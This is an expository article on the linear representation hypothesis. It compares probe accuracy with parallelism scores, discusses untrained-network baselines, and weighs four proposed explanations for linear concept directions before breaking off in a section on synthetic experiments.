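# Empirical tests of why neural networks form linear representations

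## What counts as a linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks encode concepts, such as gender or shape, as directions in the space of their internal activations. It grew out of work on word vectors in the early 2010s and now underlies many methods for reading and steering language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. Researchers agree less on why such directions form, and have pointed to the output layer of language models, the bias of gradient descent, the linear operations inside networks, and the structure of the data. Any test of these explanations depends on how one defines and measures a linear representation.

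A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its outputs are called activations. A list of d activations is a vector, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce a measure of error called the loss.

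Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a learned vector, the input embedding, for each one. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, and an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. It has 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025).

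After the last layer, the model produces one vector h for the whole context, which papers on linear representations call the embedding. It also has an unembedding vector w for each possible next token. The dot product h · w is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-odds of two tokens, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, therefore equal h · (w₁ − w₂). After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" exactly when h · (w_are − w_is) is positive. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

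### Parallel directions and how to measure them

In this literature, a concept is a property of the input that can vary, and most theories treat it as having two values. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives a concept direction for gender among royalty, and subtracting "woman" from "man" gives another among ordinary people. Gender has a linear representation if all such directions are parallel, whatever the values of the other concepts. If the differences also have the same length, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

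Accuracy on word analogies depends on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies but less than 30% on a larger, more varied one.

Experiments therefore need a graded measure. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use two concepts, shape and colour, which give four kinds of input. They average the activations for each kind, subtract the average for red circles from the average for red squares, and do the same for blue. The parallelism score, which they call abstraction, is the cosine similarity of the two differences (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths). It is 1 when the differences point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A score of 1 is equivalent to linearity as the theoretical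 literature formally defines it.

A more common tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a concept from activations. High probe accuracy is often taken as evidence of a linear representation, but it is a weaker property than parallelism. A network with only two activations is enough to see the difference. Suppose it places the four inputs at these points:

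| Colour | Circle | Square | Direction from circle to square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 2) |

The rule "square if the first number exceeds 1" is right for every red input, and "square if the second number exceeds 4" is right for every blue input. A single linear rule also classifies all four points correctly. Three times the first number plus the second gives 0 and 3 for the circles and 6 and 5 for the squares, so a threshold of 4 separates them. But the two shape directions are at right angles, and the parallelism score is 0.

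The problem appears in a probe transfer test, in which a researcher trains a probe in one context, here on red shapes, and tests it in another, here on blue shapes. The red rule uses only the first number, which is 0 for both blue shapes, so no threshold separates them. If the network had placed the blue square at (2, 3), the blue direction would also have been (2, 0), the parallelism score would have been 1, and the red rule would have worked on blue shapes without change.

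Yang and colleagues derive how the two measures are related. Let a be the parallelism score, D the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ the spread of blue activations along the probe's direction. If the activations are roughly Gaussian along that direction and the threshold is midway between the blue averages, the error rate on blue shapes is about Φ(−aD/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When D is 4σ, a score of 1 gives an error rate of about 2%, a score of 0.5 gives 16%, and a score of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing.

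The same work shows that the score falls as the interaction between shape and colour grows relative to the effect of shape. One can split the four average vectors into a part that depends on shape alone, a part that depends on colour alone, and an interaction part that separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. If these parts are orthogonal, the parallelism score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part. In the table above, the interaction and shape parts have the same length, so ν is 1 and the score is 0. The size of the colour part does not affect the score.

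### What a network scores before training

A high score may not result from training. The most direct check is to repeat the measurement on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. It reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer, classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

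Recent measurements show how large this baseline can be. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained probes on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public training checkpoints, before and after the model was trained. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied one procedure for finding interpretable features to three language models, first with trained weights and then with random ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) made the same comparison for a graph transformer that builds molecules.

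| Network and what was measured | Source | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, who receives an object | He and colleagues | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, which of two numbers is greater | He and colleagues | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb agreement across a relative clause | He and colleagues | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, simple verb agreement | He and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.00 |
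| Qwen 3.5-4B, feature score | *The Signs Were Always There* | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3-4B, feature score | *The Signs Were Always There* | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B, feature score | *The Signs Were Always There* | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Graph transformer, drug-likeness | *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* | 0.581 | 0.586 |

The scores come from different methods, so they can only be compared within a row. Chance is 0.5 for every row except the last. Training clearly matters for simple verb agreement, but it barely improves how well drug-likeness can be decoded. In the first two rows, a probe score of 1.00 is not strong evidence that Pythia has learned to track recipients or compare numbers, because random weights already give about 0.9.

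The likely reason is that random layers scramble their input but preserve much of the information in it. For the number task, He and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from its token identity, since the same numbers appeared in training and test prompts. They conclude that the task does not show that the model encodes the comparison. For the recipient task, the two versions of each prompt contain the same words in a different order, so even random attention weights must leave a trace of word order in the final activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that random networks may also sharpen structure already present in their inputs. Passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to break down into a few active features each.

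An average over layers can hide where training made a difference. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested a probe for memorised text on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The average effect with random weights was 0.188, about three fifths of the 0.323 found after training. But the effect in the random network peaked at the first layer and vanished by the sixth, while the effect in the trained network peaked at the fourth and was still present at the sixth. The comparison used only seven text sequences, so the fraction is a rough estimate.

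The same concern applies to parallelism scores, although none of these figures is one. If each input is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the shape directions are already parallel in the input. A sufficiently wide random linear layer roughly preserves angles, so the untrained network would also score close to 1. That score could not support an explanation based on gradient descent or the training objective, because neither has affected the network before training.

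### Shuffled labels and random vectors

A linear probe can generally fit any labelling of its training data, even a meaningless one, when the space has more dimensions than there are examples. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out data, and many also repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on the agreement, recipient and number tasks. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports near-chance results with shuffled labels, and adds a baseline that uses only the words of the text, without activations.

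Shuffling labels across examples does not detect a probe that has memorised particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which give each word type a fixed random label. If a probe does as well on these labels as on the real concept, its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. Neither control replaces a comparison with an untrained network. The recipient probe easily passed the shuffled-label test but still scored 0.92 on random weights.

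The baseline for measures based on angles is the cosine between two random directions. In a space of d dimensions, this cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.009 for GPT-3. A parallelism score of 0.2 is far from perfect linearity, but at a width of 768 it is more than five standard deviations above the average for random directions. If two different concepts have nearly orthogonal directions, that is weak evidence of anything, because almost any two directions in such a space are nearly orthogonal. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims that the orthogonality of independent concepts reflects learned structure. Whitening, a rescaling that makes the data vary equally in every direction, can also produce near-orthogonality by itself.

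Real activations are also not spread evenly around zero. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between pairs of GPT-2's input embeddings, and 0.53 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Subtracting one vector from another removes any offset they share, but the resulting differences are still not random. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used a stricter baseline, the differences between 1,000 pairs of tokens chosen at random from the model's own vocabulary. It measured how far directions concentrate where the vocabulary varies most. Random pairs averaged about −0.10 and concept pairs about +0.07, so zero would have been the wrong baseline.

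### Why the computation does not fix the geometry

A network can handle a concept correctly without having parallel directions for it in a hidden layer. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W. If we replace h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹, the two changes cancel, and the network computes the same output from different activations.

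In the two-dimensional example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The red shape direction moves from (2, 0) to (4, 2) and the blue one from (0, 2) to (2, 4). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, although the network's behaviour has not changed. An invertible linear map cannot make the two directions parallel or separate directions that already are. A non-linear rearrangement can do both. A network could place the blue square at (0, 5) or at (2, 3) and give the same answers, as long as the remaining layers are flexible enough to undo the rearrangement. The network's performance on its task therefore does not by itself explain linearity in hidden layers.

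The last layer's representations can change in fewer ways without affecting the model's output, because only the dot product with the unembeddings and the softmax follow them. A matching change to the unembeddings can still cancel a linear change to the embeddings, but there is no later layer to undo a nonlinear change.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the freedom to choose coordinates splits the hypothesis into several distinct claims. A group action here is a set of transformations treated as mere changes of description. If all invertible linear maps and shifts are allowed, parallel differences stay parallel and a linear probe can still read the same information, but angles and lengths can change. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarities between differences. A claim that two directions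 are exactly parallel is therefore more general than a claim that their parallelism score is 0.8, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

The architecture limits that choice. Attention compares query and key vectors by their dot product, which stays the same if the queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose. Yao and colleagues conclude that the angles between keys are not a property of the function the model computes. This change does not affect the residual stream, so their argument does not rule out claims about angles there.

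Yao and colleagues consider the reasonable objection that training produces one specific set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model one actually has. They accept this, but reply that a more general claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Explanations of why linear representations form are general claims of this kind, so a single trained network is not enough to test them.

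The versions of the hypothesis also differ in whether a concept's "direction" means the vector that the concept adds to the activations or the vector of weights that a probe uses to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". If "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1), the two vectors are not orthogonal, but a probe with weights (1, −1) responds only to "cat" and a probe with weights (0, 1) responds only to "happy". The weight vector for "cat" is 45 degrees away from the vector that "cat" adds.

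Garg and colleagues consider activations that are sums of concept vectors, with at most k concepts present at a time. The number of dimensions needed to recover the concepts grows roughly in proportion to k if the decoder can be non-linear, but roughly with the square of k if a linear probe must be able to read every concept.

### Reading a concept and using it

A probe can show that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation and the use of a representation. To test use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing a concept direction from the activations or adding more of it, and check whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept.

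In Pythia-6.9B, what a probe can read from the model sometimes differs from what the model outputs. At training step 512, a probe used by He and colleagues could tell whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. By the end of training, both had reached 100%. But in sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", the final model preferred the correct verb form in only 75% of cases, although a probe was right every time. A theory of why concepts become readable would not by itself explain why the model's output sometimes fails to reflect them.

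Lee and colleagues also question whether the hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, can be wrong. The strong version, that networks represent all features linearly, has counterexamples such as the circular codes that language models use for days of the week. The weak version, that networks represent some features linearly, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature that failed the test was not one of those features. Under the definition Lee and colleagues propose, researchers must specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. To claim that the model uses the representation, researchers must also specify an intervention and the change in output that should follow.

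The choice of feature alone can reverse a result. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which suggested a non-linear representation. When researchers instead trained linear probes to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

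Lee and colleagues observe that several of the main theoretical results on linearity apply only to the final layer, just before the unembedding, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Even this definition does not require parallel directions. The four points in the table above satisfy it without error, since one linear rule classifies every shape correctly. But their parallelism score is 0, and a probe trained on red shapes fails on blue ones. An experiment that reports only probe accuracy on pooled data cannot distinguish this code from one with a single consistent direction for shape.

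## Four explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for parallel concept directions. The log-odds account attributes them to the probabilities that a language model has to match. The gradient-descent account attributes them to the way training settles on one of the many solutions that fit the data. The linear-reader account attributes them to the matrix multiplications through which later layers read activations, and the data-geometry account to the structure of the inputs and targets. Several of these explanations could be true of the same network, and an experiment can distinguish them only where they predict different results.

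### The log-odds account

This argument involves only the output layer of a language model. Suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, the male word is four times as likely as the female one. The odds of "king" to "queen" are 0.8 to 0.2, and so are the odds of "man" to "woman". Log-odds are dot products of the context vector h with unembedding differences, so every such h satisfies two equations:

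h · (w_king − w_queen) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

h · (w_man − w_woman) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

Subtracting one equation from the other gives zero on the right-hand side, so the difference between the two gender directions has zero dot product with every such h. The two directions are therefore identical within the span of these context vectors (all the points reachable by scaling and adding them).

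Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues prove a general version in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). In their simplified model of language, a set of binary concepts determines the next token, and every combination of concept values has its own token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. If the log-odds for a concept are the same in every context that leaves it open, whatever the values of the other concepts, then the differences between unembeddings of tokens that differ only in that concept are parallel within the span of those contexts' embeddings.

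The restriction to that span matters because the gender directions can differ outside it. Suppose the third number is zero in every context vector that leaves gender open. The gender directions could then be (1.386, 0, 5) for royalty and (1.386, 0, 1) for ordinary people. Both have a dot product of 1.386 with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 1, 0), as the argument requires, but the cosine between them is 0.78. The third number affects only contexts that settle gender, such as "The queen's husband is a". In the simplified model, the wrong word has probability zero in these contexts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the theorem does not cover them.

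The assumption of constant log-odds is also strong. Jiang and colleagues justify it for statistically independent concepts, but in real text gender depends on occupation, period and much else. They prove a weaker result for dependent concepts. If a concept depends directly on n others, its directions lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, again after leaving out some contexts. The limit is two dimensions for one such dependency but 4,096 for twelve, which is the full width of LLaMA-2-7B, so the theorem would no longer restrict the directions in that model.

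Even independence does not fully guarantee the assumption. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the simplified model gives both "man" and "woman" a probability of zero, so the data do not determine their ratio. The theorem assumes that the trained network extends the usual ratio to this context.

However, directions can be parallel without equal log-odds. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that two token differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. For example, if "king" is 4 times as likely as "queen" wherever "man" is twice as likely as "woman", and 16 times as likely wherever "man" is 4 times as likely, the directions are parallel and the king-queen direction is twice as long. This result does not depend on hidden concepts,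 so it would also hold for tokens that are meaningless strings.

The algebra behind the log-odds account, however, concerns the model's own probabilities. If a researcher measured those probabilities in a trained model and found that proportional log-odds went with parallel directions, this would confirm only the algebra. To test the log-odds account, a researcher has to measure the ratios in the training data and use them to predict which concepts will have parallel directions.

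*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from unembeddings to context vectors. It derives that a context vector h is approximately a constant vector plus a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that the context gives to each value of each concept. Take two contexts that differ only in gender, so that the probability of "male" rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The log-probability of "male" rises by 4.60 and that of "female" falls by 4.60. If another pair goes from 0.001 to 0.999, both changes are 6.91, and h moves further in the same direction. But if the probability goes from 0.01 to 0.90, the log-probability of "male" rises by 4.50 while that of "female" falls by only 2.29, so h generally moves in a somewhat different direction. On this account, the changes in h are parallel only to the extent that the pairs of contexts shift the probabilities in a similar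 way.

This theorem's conditions are hard to combine with those of Jiang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues assume that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept, whereas the log-odds theorem concerns contexts that leave the concept open. Liu and colleagues also assume that different next tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, reasoning that a token is typically associated with only a few of them. This condition fails for the word pairs that researchers use to measure a gender direction, such as "king" and "queen", because the two words imply opposite genders.

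### What models with the same outputs must share

If parallel directions follow from a model's probabilities, then every model with the same probabilities should have them. Marconato and colleagues examine when this is true. Earlier researchers had settled the simplest case, which requires diversity. This means that the context vectors span all d dimensions of the representation space, and so do the vectors obtained by subtracting one reference token's unembedding from the others.

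Suppose two models have the same width, one satisfies this condition, and both give the same next-token probabilities for every text. Then an invertible matrix M maps one model's context vectors to the other's, and the inverse transpose of M does the same for the unembedding differences. Invertible matrices preserve exact parallelism, so either all such models have it or none do, regardless of how they were trained.

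The main theorem of Marconato and colleagues requires neither diversity nor equal widths. In general, two models with the same probabilities must be related by an invertible linear map only in the part of the space that contributes to the dot products. The rest can vary freely, even non-linearly. In the example above, if the third number were zero in every context vector, including those that settle gender, one could change the second gender direction from (1.386, 0, 1) to (1.386, 0, −2) without affecting any output. The cosine between the two gender directions would then fall from 0.78 to −0.64.

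The result also covers relations between entities. The relation "is the capital of" is linear if a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) takes the context vector for each subject (e.g. "Rome") to the vector for that subject followed by "is the capital of". Marconato and colleagues show that this linearity also holds in all equivalent models or in none, provided that it lies in the part of the space that affects the output. When it holds for the relevant answers, a linear probe on the subject's context vector can recover the probabilities of those answers.

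All of this assumes identical probabilities, which separately trained models only approximate. Marconato and colleagues add that no such model can match the true distribution exactly, because a softmax never outputs zero and some sequences never occur in real text. The theorem also covers only the final context vectors and the unembeddings. Two networks with identical outputs can differ much more in their middle layers, as the earlier example of a rearranged hidden layer showed.

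When diversity holds, using gradient descent rather than another optimiser can affect exact parallelism at the last layer only by changing the trained model's probabilities. But parallelism scores below 1 may still depend on training in other ways, because an invertible matrix can change them.

The unused part of the space is also unconstrained, so it could be heavily distorted. Marconato and colleagues point out that these distortions must be small in practice. Researchers often see parallel directions in plots of the leading principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), and large distortions would dominate such plots and hide the parallelism. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the usual model widths may happen to satisfy diversity, or that the training algorithm or the architecture favours less distorted solutions. They test neither possibility.

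The probabilities determine the dot product between a difference of two context vectors and a difference of two unembeddings, but not the angle between them. Multiplying the context differences by the invertible matrix M and the unembedding differences by its inverse transpose keeps the dot product the same but can change the cosine. If the two kinds of direction are closely aligned in trained models, something other than the probabilities must explain the alignment.

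### The gradient-descent account

Jiang and colleagues offer a second argument because their first does not explain why directions in their simulations came out nearly parallel even when the dependencies between concepts were random. The second argument concerns the contexts that the log-odds theorem leaves out, which are those that determine the concept's value.

Let h_m be a context vector that fixes gender as male and h_f one that fixes it as female, and let Δ be the difference w_king − w_queen. After the male context, the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" is exp(−Δ · h_m), and it should be zero. After the female context, the ratio of "king" to "queen" is exp(Δ · h_f), and it should also be zero. Training on these two requirements alone amounts to minimising

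exp(−Δ · h_m) + exp(Δ · h_f).

This is a binary classification task within next-token prediction. The two context vectors are the examples, and Δ is the classifier that must give them opposite signs. No finite Δ brings the loss to zero, so gradient descent keeps making Δ longer. An earlier theorem on losses of this kind shows that Δ's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the examples by the widest gap for a vector of given length. The classifier for "man" and "woman" has the same two examples, so it converges to the same direction.

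For example, let h_m be (1, 1) and h_f be (−1, 1), so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Suppose the royal gender direction starts at (0, 3) and the ordinary one at (0, −3), so their cosine is −1. With very small steps, gradient descent raises the first coordinate of each and shrinks the second towards zero. When the first coordinate reaches 3, the directions are about (3, 0.48) and (3, −0.48), and their cosine is 0.95. The cosine approaches 1 with further training.

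The formal result (Theorem 4) applies when the context vectors are fixed and only the unembeddings are trained, on a loss that contains only these exponential terms. It assumes that the two context vectors differ. They must also not point in the same direction, since no classifier without a constant term could then give them opposite signs. Theorem 5 covers the case where the context vectors are trained too. It assumes instead that the two context vectors and all the token differences start out at right angles to one another and equal in length, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions. Then the token differences become parallel to one another and to h_m − h_f, because each training step adds a little of the context vectors to the token differences and vice versa, which makes the two sets more alike.

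Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify the problem by analysing one subproblem of next-token prediction and using plain gradient descent instead of the stochastic version common in practice. They argue that the subproblem matters because probabilities near zero require large differences between unembeddings, and so dominate the directions.

The gradient-descent account relies on the structure of the data more than its name suggests. The proof splits the loss into a separate problem for each pair of tokens, and every pair receives the same two examples. Gradient descent ensures that each problem has a unique answer, but the answers agree because the contexts are shared. If royal words and ordinary words occurred in different contexts, the proof would not show that their gender directions are parallel. Data also matters in an illustration by Jiang and colleagues. When a model with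 three concepts learns from too few kinds of context, the direction for one concept varies with the value of another, and a larger set of contexts removes this dependence.

In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) shows how the log-odds and gradient-descent accounts fit together. He fixes the context vectors and trains the unembeddings on the full cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models. The solution has two parts. The first matches the log-odds of the tokens that follow each context in the training data, and it converges to finite values. The second lowers the probability of tokens that never follow a given context. It grows without limit, but its direction converges to that of the solution to a maximum-margin problem.

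Because only the second part keeps growing, it eventually determines the direction of the whole unembedding matrix. That direction depends on which tokens ever follow which contexts, not on how often they do, whereas frequencies are essential to the log-odds account. Training long enough should therefore shift the geometry from one that depends on frequencies to one that doesn't, though the theorem does not show how far this shift goes in a real language model. Its conditions are certain to hold when the vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts and the context vectors are linearly independent, but language models see far more contexts than they have dimensions. The theorem also does not involve concepts, so parallel directions would again require different pairs of tokens to share their contexts.

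### The linear-reader account

The third explanation is that the next layer can read a concept more easily if the same direction always represents it. That layer multiplies the activation vector h by a weight matrix, so each of its units starts by taking the dot product of its weights w with h. If "male" adds the same vector v to h in every context, it always adds w · v to that dot product, and one set of weights is enough to read the concept everywhere. If the vector changed with context, the network might need extra non-linear units to identify the context first. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about transformers, in which attention and the unembedding both read the residual stream through matrices.

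The argument is a more direct reason to expect linear probes to work than to expect parallel directions. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a single linear readout with weights of 3 and 1 separated all squares from all circles, even though the two shape directions were at right angles and so had a parallelism score of 0.

A stronger requirement is that changing the shape shifts the reader's dot product by the same amount for red and blue. This still fixes only one component of each direction, the one along the reader's weights. With weights (1, 0), the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) both shift the result by 1, although their cosine is −0.92. Agreement in more dimensions requires more readers with different weights. The algebra is the same as in the log-odds argument, with the readers' weights in place of the context vectors. The two accounts are therefore hard to separate at the output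 layer, where the unembedding is itself a linear reader.

Saurez and colleagues add an argument from limited space. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 dimensions, so the tokens cannot all have orthogonal vectors. Saurez and colleagues argue that if tokens share attributes and each context involves only a few of them, the best solution is to make each unembedding a weighted sum of attribute vectors. "King" would be a royal vector plus a male vector, and "queen" would be the royal vector plus a female vector. If the weights are equal, "king" minus "queen" is the male vector minus the female vector, and so is "man" minus "woman".

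Representing each token as a sum of attribute vectors would explain parallel directions, but a shortage of dimensions alone does not imply such a sum. A model could also place 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions using nearly orthogonal random vectors, which have no common direction for gender. Tokens share attributes, and this property of the data favours the sum.

Saurez and colleagues present their account as complementary to that of Jiang and colleagues. They argue that optimisation determines how a network learns its representations, and the architecture limits the form they can take. But the two accounts predict different results from replacing the linear output layer with a non-linear one. The linear-reader account predicts that this would remove the need for linear structure, while Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to the choice of architecture.

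### The data-geometry account

In the last account, representations are linear because the data already are, at least in part. Yang and colleagues derive this for a network with two linear layers and a squared-error loss. Their formula uses the ratio ν introduced earlier, which compares the interaction part of the average vectors with the shape part, here measured once for the inputs (νₓ) and once for the targets (ν_y). At the end of training, the parallelism score in the hidden layer is

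(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

The formula reflects how each part grows in the hidden layer, where its squared length eventually becomes proportional to the product of its lengths in the inputs and in the targets. The derivation assumes that the parts are orthogonal and that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues also have exact solutions for how the score changes before the end of training.

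The choice of targets can then determine the final score. Suppose each coloured shape has its own input unit, so that the four inputs are unrelated and νₓ is 1. If the targets are one number for shape and one for colour, they contain no interaction, so ν_y is 0 and the final score is 1. If the targets give each of the four combinations its own output unit, ν_y is 1 and the final score is 0. Both sets of targets identify the shape and colour completely. If ν_y is 0.25, the final score is 1/3.

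This argument differs from the gradient-descent account in two ways. It does not need a softmax or an exponential loss, and it allows the score to settle below 1 even after unlimited training. Yang and colleagues point out the second difference, noting that earlier theories predict perfect parallelism at the end of training, whereas networks trained on realistic data seldom reach it.

For language, the relevant data are counts of which words occur together. A word-vector model compresses a table of these counts into a few hundred dimensions, and a good compression keeps the directions along which the table varies most. If "king" differs from "queen" in the same way that "man" differs from "woman", for instance by occurring more often near "he" and less often near "she", the compressed vectors keep that shared difference.

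When the table's entries are logarithms of probabilities, this becomes the log-odds argument applied to a corpus. Jiang and colleagues observe that several older explanations of word vectors rest on matching probability ratios. In the data geometry explanation, the size of each pattern also matters. A difference that accounts for much of the variation should survive compression and form early, while a weak one may disappear even if its log-odds are perfectly regular.

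This account can become too easy to defend, because text contains so many regularities that someone who finds a linear representation can usually find a statistic to match it. The account is informative only if it specifies the statistic and the expected geometry in advance, as the formula for coloured shapes does.

### Risky predictions and post hoc explanations

A prediction is risky here if someone stated it before observing the result and at least one rival explanation does not make the same prediction. A post hoc explanation is one that researchers devised to fit results they already knew. It may still be true, but those results cannot also count as tests of it.

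Researchers had known since the early 2010s that word vectors show parallel directions, so all four explanations, which were proposed later, had to account for this. The gradient-descent explanation also followed a more specific result. Jiang and colleagues turned to it after their own simulations had produced linearity without the log-odds assumption.

Beyond those facts, the same account predicts that differences between context vectors will point the same way as differences between token vectors. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish tokens than with most unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

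Any model that prefers French words after French text must have a positive dot product between the two differences, however it was trained, so this result is weaker support than it seems. Only the size of the cosine is specific to the gradient-descent account. The log-odds account can explain a modest cosine, but would have had difficulty explaining one near 1.

Papers usually present a theorem and its experiments together, so readers rarely know which came first. They can instead check whether the explanation implies the result without any quantity chosen to fit that result, and whether the opposite result would have been evidence against the explanation.

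Which results would refute an account also depends on how much it claims. Jiang and colleagues prove that their mechanism is enough to produce linearity under certain conditions. Finding parallel directions in a network with a squared-error loss would show that linearity can also arise in another way, but it would not refute their claim. An experiment would refute it only by satisfying the conditions and finding no linearity. By contrast, Saurez and colleagues claim that linear readers make a certain structure necessary, so a counterexample in an ordinary transformer would be more damaging.

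Some manipulations separate the accounts better than others. Label smoothing replaces the zeros in the training targets with small positive numbers, which makes all log-odds finite. The log-odds argument could then extend to contexts that fully determine a concept's value, but the gradient-descent argument would lose the unlimited growth it depends on. Linear structure in the middle layers also helps separate the accounts, because the theorems of Jiang and colleagues apply only at the output. But researchers already knew about that structure, so it is weaker evidence than a new result would be.

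The table lists what each account predicts for six kinds of evidence. Some entries are inferences from the papers' arguments, because the papers do not discuss every case. The last column marks the kinds of evidence that cannot distinguish between the accounts because their predictions agree.

| Evidence | Log-odds | Gradient descent | Linear reader | Data geometry | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
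| Layer | Last layer only | Last layer only | Any layer that a linear map reads | Any layer | All four allow linearity at the last layer |
| Training time | Rises until the log-odds match the data, then stops | Keeps rising after the predictions are right | Appears as later layers start to use the concept | Strong patterns first; may settle below 1 | All four allow a rise while the loss falls |
| Loss function | Must fit log-probabilities | Must keep rewarding larger weights | Any loss, if the readers are linear | Any loss; the targets matter more | All four allow linearity with softmax and cross-entropy |
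| Architecture | Only the softmax output matters | Only the softmax output matters | A non-linear readout permits other codes | Depth and non-linearity change the score | All four allow linearity in a standard transformer |
| Data frequency | Ratios between tokens matter, not totals | Eventually, only which tokens ever follow which contexts | No direct prediction | Patterns with more variation form first | All four allow poor directions for rare words |
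| Exceptions | Token pairs whose log-odds are not proportional | Token pairs that occur in different contexts | Concepts that only non-linear components read | Concepts that interact strongly in inputs and targets | Log-odds and data geometry both expect exceptions where concepts interact |

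## Tests on synthetic data with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind real text, or knows how often they occur together. Researchers who generate the training data themselves know every concept and every probability, so they can work out what an explanation implies about the trained network before they look at it.

### Random graphs of binary concepts

Jiang and colleagues simulated the simplified model of language for which they prove their theorems. Each run starts with a random directed graph over three to seven binary concepts. An arrow from royalty to gender, for example, means that the probability of "male" depends on whether the person is royal. They draw each of these probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7 and sample lists of concept values from the graph. A random mask hides some of the values, and a model has to predict the full list from the rest.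 The masked list represents the context, and the full list represents the next token. Seven concepts give 128 tokens and 2,187 contexts, because each concept in a context can have either value or be hidden.

The model consists only of trainable vectors, one for each context and one for each token, and a softmax that turns their dot products into probabilities. The vectors have as many dimensions as there are concepts. Contexts and tokens enter as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input marks "royal, male" as similar to "royal, female". Jiang and colleagues train the vectors with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100.

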